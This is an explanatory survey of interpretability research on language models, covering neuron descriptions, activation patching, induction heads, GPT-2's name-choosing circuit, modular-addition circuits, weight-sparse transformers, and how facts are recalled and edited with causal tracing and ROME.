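This comparison is easy because it uses random text. Suppose a neuron fires only for Colorado but its description is "places in the American West", and 4% of random passages mention such places. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds of passage, a judge who follows the description will accept every Colorado passage and wrongly accept 4% of the others, scoring 98%. The test would need passages about Utah and Wyoming to expose the mistake. The 95% figure therefore shows that descriptions usually identify the right subject, but not how precise they are.

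Two harder tests came closer to measuring how precise the description is. In the first, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token, in the range where it fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues then removed the neuron and substituted the estimates, which repaired 73% of the damage that any such substitution could have repaired. A description of only the general subject would probably do much worse, because the estimates must be roughly right in both strength and position. In the second test, a model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence about what causes the neuron's strongest activations, but weaker evidence about its ordinary ones.

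The results also depend on the choice of texts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, asked which documents Goodfire had used and proposed harder material, including gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Such material matters for safety because the reason to look inside a model is to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations, whereas for familiar text the prompt may be just as informative as the neurons.

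### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's figure for concentration came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The other three families of dense models, which run all their parameters for every token, followed the same pattern.

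| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At one second each, a person would need more than three days to read the 286,000 neuron labels for a single token. Arora and colleagues' circuit has only 100 neurons because it covers one choice between two verb forms, while the larger number is needed to preserve nearly all of a model's ability to predict any text. An auditor who knows which behaviour to investigate therefore has a much easier task than one who wants to know everything the model is doing.

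The same study found a problem with Goodfire's count, which had left out the neurons in the model's shared expert. When inneratom-ai included them, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12% for the same limit on the rise in loss.

Expert routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly numbers to one expert, every neuron in that expert will fire mostly on numbers, even if it would also respond to many other tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard clustering program, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens first. inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on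 the token itself.

Other researchers objected to the broader conclusion. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who has answered critics of the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, said that Cammarata's essay amounted to little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Goodfire's technical paper, published three weeks after his remark, partly answers his objection by showing that the descriptions have measurable predictive power. But readable neurons still leave open how they combine, and Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change overall. A later section covers Jacob Hilton's much lower estimate of how much researchers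 understand.

### Where superposition may remain

Even if most neurons are readable, superposition could still exist elsewhere in the model. LaMDA's 4.2 million neurons all write to a residual stream with 8,192 dimensions. Their output vectors can't all be perpendicular, so thousands of neurons with different functions must share the same dimensions. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons of a feed-forward layer, because the residual stream needs it more and having it everywhere would create too much interference. SAEs would then suit the residual stream, and neurons would suit the feed-forward layers. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on Claude's residual stream, and nobody in the dispute claims to be able to read its individual dimensions.

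How easy a neuron looks to interpret also depends on whether one studies its input or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens from the previous section to read what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times its output makes "John" more likely, though from its inputs alone it would look like a typical polysemantic neuron. An earlier automated description of when the neuron fires had not mentioned the name.

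Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could add one concept in one text and a different one in another.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compared neurons with trained tools on practical tasks. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons are therefore useful for both tasks without extra training.

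## Mechanisms worked out in full in small models

Even a correct label for every neuron would not show how the neurons work together. To find out, researchers change a component's output partway through a run and let the remaining layers continue with the altered values. If the model's answer changes, the answer depended on that component. Repeating this across a model can reveal a *circuit*, a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable task. Researchers have worked out several circuits in detail, nearly all in models far smaller than LaMDA.

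### Ablation and activation patching

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher suspects that one attention head contributes to the answer. In an *ablation*, the researcher removes the head's output and runs the rest of the model as usual. The simplest ablation sets the output to zero, but later layers may rely on the head's typical output, so zeroing it can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to Paris. *Mean ablation* instead replaces the output with its average over many texts.

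An ablation doesn't show which information the head carried. It might have been that the sentence is in English, that it is about a place, or that the place is the Eiffel Tower. *Activation patching* separates these possibilities by comparing two prompts that differ in only one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model. The first uses the "clean" prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and the program stores the activations. The second uses a "corrupted" prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the program replaces the chosen head's output with the one stored in the first run.

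The result is the share of the effect that the patch restores:

share restored = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted),

where D is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If D is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the share is 3.5 / 7 = 0.5, so this one head restored half of the difference.

Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so this test would miss a head that handles only the language or the kind of question. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a researcher could pair the English Colosseum prompt with an Italian one to find where the model represents the language.

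The direction of copying also matters, because a researcher who tries only one direction can miss real parts of the circuit. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. For example, heads A and B might both feed into head C. If C requires both, restoring A alone doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either one is enough for C, restoring A alone recovers the answer, but corrupting A alone does no harm because B still works.

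### Induction heads

In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic found a mechanism in two-layer transformers that continues the pattern "A B … A" with "B". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for it in 34 transformers of many sizes. One of their examples is the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, which repeats the name "Dursley". If the tokenizer splits "Dursleys" into "Durs" and "leys", the mechanism continues the second "Durs" with "leys".

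The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a *previous-token head* adds information about each token's predecessor to that token's vector, so the vector of the first "leys" records that "Durs" came before it. In the later layer, the *induction head* computes a query from the second "Durs" that matches the keys of tokens preceded by "Durs". It therefore attends to the first "leys" and raises the logit of "leys". An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot do this because the induction head needs the output of the previous-token head.

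The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Researchers therefore test for it by giving a model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. In the copy, an induction head attends to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence and makes that token more likely as the next prediction.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from a longer text by subtracting its loss at the 500th token from its loss at the 50th. Early in training the gain was under 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it jumped to around 0.4, which means the probability given to the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change left a visible bump in the loss curve. Some predictions got worse, such as the first "Mrs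 Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

Two sudden changes at the same time could have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. They let each head blend the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

k_j ← s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1},

where training sets s between 0 and 1. This makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models now showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads from the trained model eliminated almost all the gain from context. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

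Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) partly explained when induction heads appear during training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, they analysed a simplified transformer mathematically and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length.

### Doubts about learning from examples

Olsson and colleagues proposed that a looser form of induction head, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. But they measured in-context learning by how much a model's loss fell over the course of a long text, which is different from GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples.

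In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the second ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output seems to represent the task itself. To find function-vector heads, they averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital, then inserted the average into a prompt whose example answers they had shuffled. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

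Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on new tasks. Removing induction heads also did some damage, but the two groups overlap in behaviour. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. But on Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in most of the models.

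Many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so induction might still be a stage that models have to pass through. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a billion-parameter model. They left a token out of the loss whenever an induction head could have predicted it from an earlier matching pair, so the model got no reward for copying. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

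The resulting model had fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. On 34 tasks whose answers generally cannot be copied from the prompt, it scored 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some prompts contained the right answer by chance because another example shared it. When those prompts were excluded, the resulting model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. So a model can learn to use examples without the usual surge of induction heads. However, both models were weak at these tasks, and the main comparison used only one training run of each kind.

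Induction heads still matter when the task is to continue a pattern. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Other components contribute too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in a 70-million-parameter model, removing the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward layer beside it lowered the score by 2.16.

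### Heads that fetch text from earlier in the input

Induction heads seem to help models fetch items from earlier in their input in the right order. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues studied how models, after a repeated item, tend to favour the item that followed it the first time. Removing the strongest induction heads greatly weakened this tendency, and it harmed the recall of lists in order more than removing random heads did. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), the damage from removing induction heads kept growing over the course of a 4,096-token text, while the damage from removing function-vector heads levelled off.

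### How GPT-2 small chooses the right name

The most closely studied circuit predicts the next word after openings such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, prefers the correct name (here "Mary") to the other name ("John") in 99.3% of such sentences. The correct name's logit is 3.56 higher on average. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attributed most of this difference to 26 of the heads.

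They paired each sentence with a matching one that had three unrelated names, none of them repeated. They then used *path patching*, which changes what a head passes to one chosen destination without changing its other effects. Working backwards from the output, they first identified the heads that directly affect the two names' logits, then the heads that influence those heads, and so on back to the start of the sentence. They found that the model chooses the name by elimination.

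| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Records, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | Links the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | Links the second "John" to the word after the first, which also signals a repeat |
| Subject-inhibition | Carries this signal to the last word and turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
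| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" from the last word and raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

The signal about the repeated name mostly encodes its position. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output from sentences that had a different name in the same position, almost nothing changed, but most of the effect disappeared when the replacement indicated a different position. Induction heads usually predict the next word, but here they supply a position, so a head's usual role is an unreliable guide to what it does in a particular circuit.

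Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways, including tests of *faithfulness* and *minimality*. To test faithfulness, they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit. The correct name's lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit preserved 87% of it. To test minimality, they checked that every head in the circuit changed the lead by at least 1% of its original value in some setting.

The circuit did worst on *completeness*. If it contains everything the model uses, removing some heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M should leave the two performing alike:

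incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

where F is the average lead of the correct name. The gap was small for random sets of heads and for whole types. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original lead, so the model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

Removing all three name movers lowered the correct name's lead by only 5%, because backup heads took over. An ordinary ablation would therefore have suggested that the name movers hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network.

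Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit works by finding the repeated name, so repeating both names should confuse it. With "Mary had a good day" inserted between the two events, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also left the feed-forward layers in place throughout, and the model could not do the task when all of those layers except the first were removed.

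### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% depends heavily on how the circuit is tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with several reasonable variations on the method, and some gave scores above 100% or below zero. Ablating connections between heads instead of whole heads raised the score. Using activations from another sentence instead of an average lowered it, as did ablating at every word instead of only the positions that the circuit leaves out.

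The percentage even depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's lead is 6 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's leads are 4.2 and 2. Averaging first gives 3.1 / 3.5, or 89%. Dividing first gives 70% and 200%, which average 135%. In the real data, some prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands. So the circuit matches the model well on average but poorly on many individual sentences.

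Miller and colleagues argue that for some of these choices no option is correct, because the ablation partly defines the task. Setting a head's output to zero also removes the information that a name should come next. Replacing the output with its average over sentences of the same kind keeps that information, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. Zeros suit a researcher who wants the circuit to cover both predicting that a name comes next and choosing which one.

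The way researchers corrupt the prompt also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2's heads one at a time, after exchanging the names or adding random noise to the repeated name's embedding. Only the noise method detected one of the duplicate-token heads, and by the measure they recommend, each method found only one of the three name movers. They prefer exchanging names, because noise gives the model inputs unlike those from ordinary text.

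### Subject-verb agreement

An attention head is a large unit that may do several jobs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. One task was subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", where the model has to ignore the nearer noun. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that their circuits for this task had fewer than 250 nodes. Marks, Rager and colleagues also used features to correct a classifier. People picked out features that should have been irrelevant to its decision, and removing those features worked better than removing neurons.

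*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* tracks how subject-verb agreement develops during the training of Pythia-1b, an open model with a billion parameters. Certain neurons influence the choice between singular and plural, and attention heads carry forward whether the subject is singular or plural. As training continued, fewer neurons were needed to control the choice, and a different head began carrying most of this information. A circuit found at one stage of training may therefore no longer describe the model at the end, even if the model's answers look the same.

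### Addition by rotation

The most complete account is of an artificial task, modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. If there are 12 hours, 8 + 7 = 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this on a clock with 113 hours and worked out the whole method it had learned. The network represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation.

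On a 12-hour face each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 at 210. The network has the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with the identities

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

Here the cosine of the sum is (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0, and the sine is (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5), which is exactly 1 with unrounded values. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, which is 3 on the clock. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

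One circle separates neighbouring answers poorly. With 113 hours, the correct answer would score 1 and the answer next to it 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation on several circles with different step sizes and adds the scores. The table extends the 12-hour example with a second circle that has steps of 150 degrees.

| Answer | 30-degree steps | 150-degree steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
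| 3 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses this method by examining its weights and activations and by removing individual frequencies. Their analysis also explained *grokking*, in which the network first memorised its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, began to get new sums right. The rotation method had been developing gradually before this jump, which came as the memorised answers faded.

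*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks trained on modular multiplication turn it into addition, much as logarithms do. In arithmetic modulo 7, where only the remainder after dividing by 7 counts, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 4, one can write them as 3² and 3⁴ and add the exponents to get 3⁶, which equals 1. Earlier analyses had not revealed this method because they used frequencies suited to addition, which made the networks seem to use a mixture of all frequencies with no clear pattern.

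### Transformers with most weights at zero

Developers can train a model to be easier to interpret instead of analyzing an ordinary one. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

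They then gave the models 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task while everything else stayed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The few components in each circuit were sufficient for its task, and also necessary, because removing them severely damaged performance.

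One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Early in the model, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

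Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Longer text lowers the average. One open bracket among 10 tokens averages 0.1 and two average 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But two among 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The real model made this mistake, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it mistake a flat list for a nested one.

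Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. They have not been able to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt such models will ever compete with the best ordinary ones. They chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because these looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one by one, which is not true of an ordinary 70-million-parameter model.

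### What carries over to larger models

Some findings from small models do transfer to other models. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in all their models with more than one layer. Gao and colleagues' sparse model failed on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. They also tried to make the link more direct by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with a translator between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

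The roles of components change with model size. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered less for learning from examples as models grew, so the 70-million-parameter model would have been a poor guide to the 7-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, which is about three times the size of GPT-2 small. As in the smaller model, only a few heads directly affected the choice of name, but some of them did not attend to either name, and Wang and colleagues did not work out what those heads did.

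Even two networks of the same size can solve the same task differently. Some networks trained on modular addition use a method nicknamed the "pizza", which differs in its details from the "clock" method above. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. If that is typical, researchers may be able to learn from a small model's circuit what kind of method to look for in a large model, but they would still have to find the heads and neurons that carry it out.

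## How facts are recalled from the parameters

The name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small picks between words that are already in the prompt. To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model has to supply a word that isn't in the prompt. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Its parameters must therefore contain some link between the Space Needle and Seattle, and researchers have tried to find where that link is and how it affects the prediction.

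### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

LaMDA's feed-forward layers have a gate, but the older models in most of these studies use a simpler kind with two matrices. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that such a layer resembles a lookup table that accepts partial matches. Its output is a sum over its neurons,

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ,

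where x is the token's vector and f is a function such as ReLU. Each neuron has a *key* kᵢ from the first matrix and a *value* vᵢ from the second. (Attention has keys and values too, but they are separate.) The better x matches a key, the more of that neuron's value the layer adds to the residual stream.

Suppose the vector at the end of "The Space Needle" is (2, 1) and the layer has three neurons. The first entry of a value raises the logit of "Seattle", and the second raises the logit of "Paris".

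| Key responds to | Key | Match x·k | After ReLU | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in Seattle | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Sewing | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Famous towers | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

The layer adds (3.5, 1), which puts "Seattle" 2.5 ahead of "Paris".

To see what real keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They collected the 25 passages that activated each neuron most strongly, and graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every set. In the lower nine layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more patterns concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows.

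They also converted each value into a prediction, much as the logit lens does, and compared the prediction's top token with the word that followed the key's best-matching passage. The two almost never agreed in the lower ten layers. Above that, agreement rose to 3.5%, still low but far better than the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. One neuron responded to phrases such as "owing in large", and its value favoured "part", which was the correct next word in 92% of the 50 passages that activated the neuron most strongly.

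That neuron stores a stock phrase rather than a fact, and few predictions depend on one neuron alone. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. The Space Needle's location could therefore be spread over many neurons that also contribute to other predictions. Individual neurons are still fairly interpretable, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found.

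A single matrix can also store many associations without a separate neuron for each. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a construction that stores a whole table of next-word probabilities:

W = Σ_v Σ_u log π(u | v) · w_U(u) w_E(v)ᵀ,

where π(u | v) is the probability that word u follows word v, w_E(v) is the embedding of v, and w_U(u) is the direction that raises the logit of u. If the embeddings are nearly perpendicular, multiplying W by the embedding of "Space" cancels the entries for every other word. What remains adds the log of each word's probability after "Space" to that word's logit. These logs are never above zero, so the matrix favours likely words by lowering them less than unlikely ones.

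### The three steps of recall

A lookup at one token doesn't explain how the answer reaches a later token. GPT-J's tokenizer splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so "le" is the first position where the model has the whole name. The model makes its prediction five tokens later, at "of".

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-J and a 48-layer version of GPT-2 recall facts. They tested each model on about 1,200 facts that it completed correctly. Each fact has a *subject* (the Space Needle), a *relation* (being in a city) and an *attribute* (Seattle). In their account, the early feed-forward layers first add a lot of information about the subject to the subject's last token. Information about the relation then passes to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use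 the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's last token.

For the first step, they applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. The subject's averaged embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2, so the layers must have added most of this information. Zeroing ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that token cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

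*Attention knockout* revealed the order of the other two steps. This method sets the attention scores between chosen tokens to minus infinity, so softmax gives those scores zero weight and no information passes directly between the tokens. Blocking the final token's access to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%, and blocking its access to the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The first effect came from earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject.

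To study extraction, researchers checked whether the top word in the vector that attention added to the final token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, it was in at least one layer for 68.2% of the facts, but for only 30.2% when the final token had no access to the subject. The attention heads did more than copy the subject's most prominent word. When extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector but first in the vector that attention added.

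The attention heads themselves may store some of the knowledge. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's parameters alone linked the subject to the attribute, so such a head can help supply the answer as well as move it.

The account has gaps. For nearly a third of the facts, attention never produced the answer as its top word, although feed-forward layers sometimes did. Several measurements depend on the logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as additive, so a model could arrive at "Seattle" through several contributions that each favour it only slightly. A test for a single decisive contribution would miss this.

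The roles of feed-forward and attention layers in recalling facts also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers matter most in GPT-style models, but finds that Qwen-based models concentrate factual associations more in attention.

### Causal tracing

The work on extraction built on an earlier search for where facts are stored. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching that they called *causal tracing*. Their corrupted run used the same prompt with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which made the right answer much less likely. They then restored one vector at a time from the clean run. The effect of a restored vector is

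P(answer | noise, vector restored) − P(answer | noise).

For the Space Needle sentence in GPT-J, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.4, that vector's effect would be 0.399.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention outputs. Vectors near the end of the network at the final token also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to output the answer there.

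A restored vector in a low layer might contain the answer, or it might only give later layers what they need to look it up. To tell these apart, Meng and colleagues restored such vectors while holding the later feed-forward outputs at their noisy values. The restored vectors then lost their effect. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values instead made no comparable difference, so the lookup seems to happen in the middle feed-forward layers. Tracing gave a similar result in the two-layer toy model of *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), where the first feed-forward layer mattered more than the second.

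### Changing a fact by editing one matrix

If a middle layer stores the fact, changing that layer should change the answer. Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alters only the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, W, whose columns are the neurons' values. It needs two vectors. The vector k\* lists the activations of all the layer's neurons at the end of the subject's name, averaged over several short texts. In the three-neuron example it is (3, 0, 1). The vector v\* is the output that would make the model answer "Paris", found by a search that also tries to preserve the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a". The edit is

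Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

where C records how neurons are active together in ordinary text. After the edit, Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly.

Suppose v\* is (1, 3.5), the reverse of the current output of (3.5, 1), and ignore C. The output must change by (−2.5, 2.5), and the edit divides this change among the neurons in proportion to their activations. The value of the "landmarks in Seattle" neuron becomes (0.25, 0.75), and that of the "famous towers" neuron becomes (0.25, 1.25). The new output is 3 × (0.25, 0.75) + (0.25, 1.25) = (1, 3.5), which favours "Paris".

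But if Pike Place Market activates only the first neuron, with strength 1, the edit also moves the market's output towards Paris, from (1, 0) to (0.25, 0.75). Including C reduces this damage by concentrating the change on combinations of neurons that other text rarely uses.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit should also work when someone rewords the prompt, and it should not change facts about similar subjects. These are their results for 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL.

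| Method | New fact more probable than old | Same, with prompt reworded | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning, size of changes limited | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Each kind of fine-tuning did well on one of the last two measures and badly on the other, while ROME did well on both. After the Curie edit, the model generated text in which Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer. Human raters found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from the limited fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent.

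ROME worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where the effects measured by tracing were also largest. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that facts are stored there.

### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

That match was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked it fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. Tracing gave different layers for different facts, and many of the 652 facts they traced in GPT-J appeared to be stored outside the layers that researchers usually edit. If an edit has to replace a fact where it is stored, it should work best in the layer with the largest tracing effect for that fact.

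Edits did not work better on facts with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, they worked slightly worse on those facts (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Tracing might be more useful for other kinds of edit, so the paper also tested erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer when noise is added to the subject, which is the task most like tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

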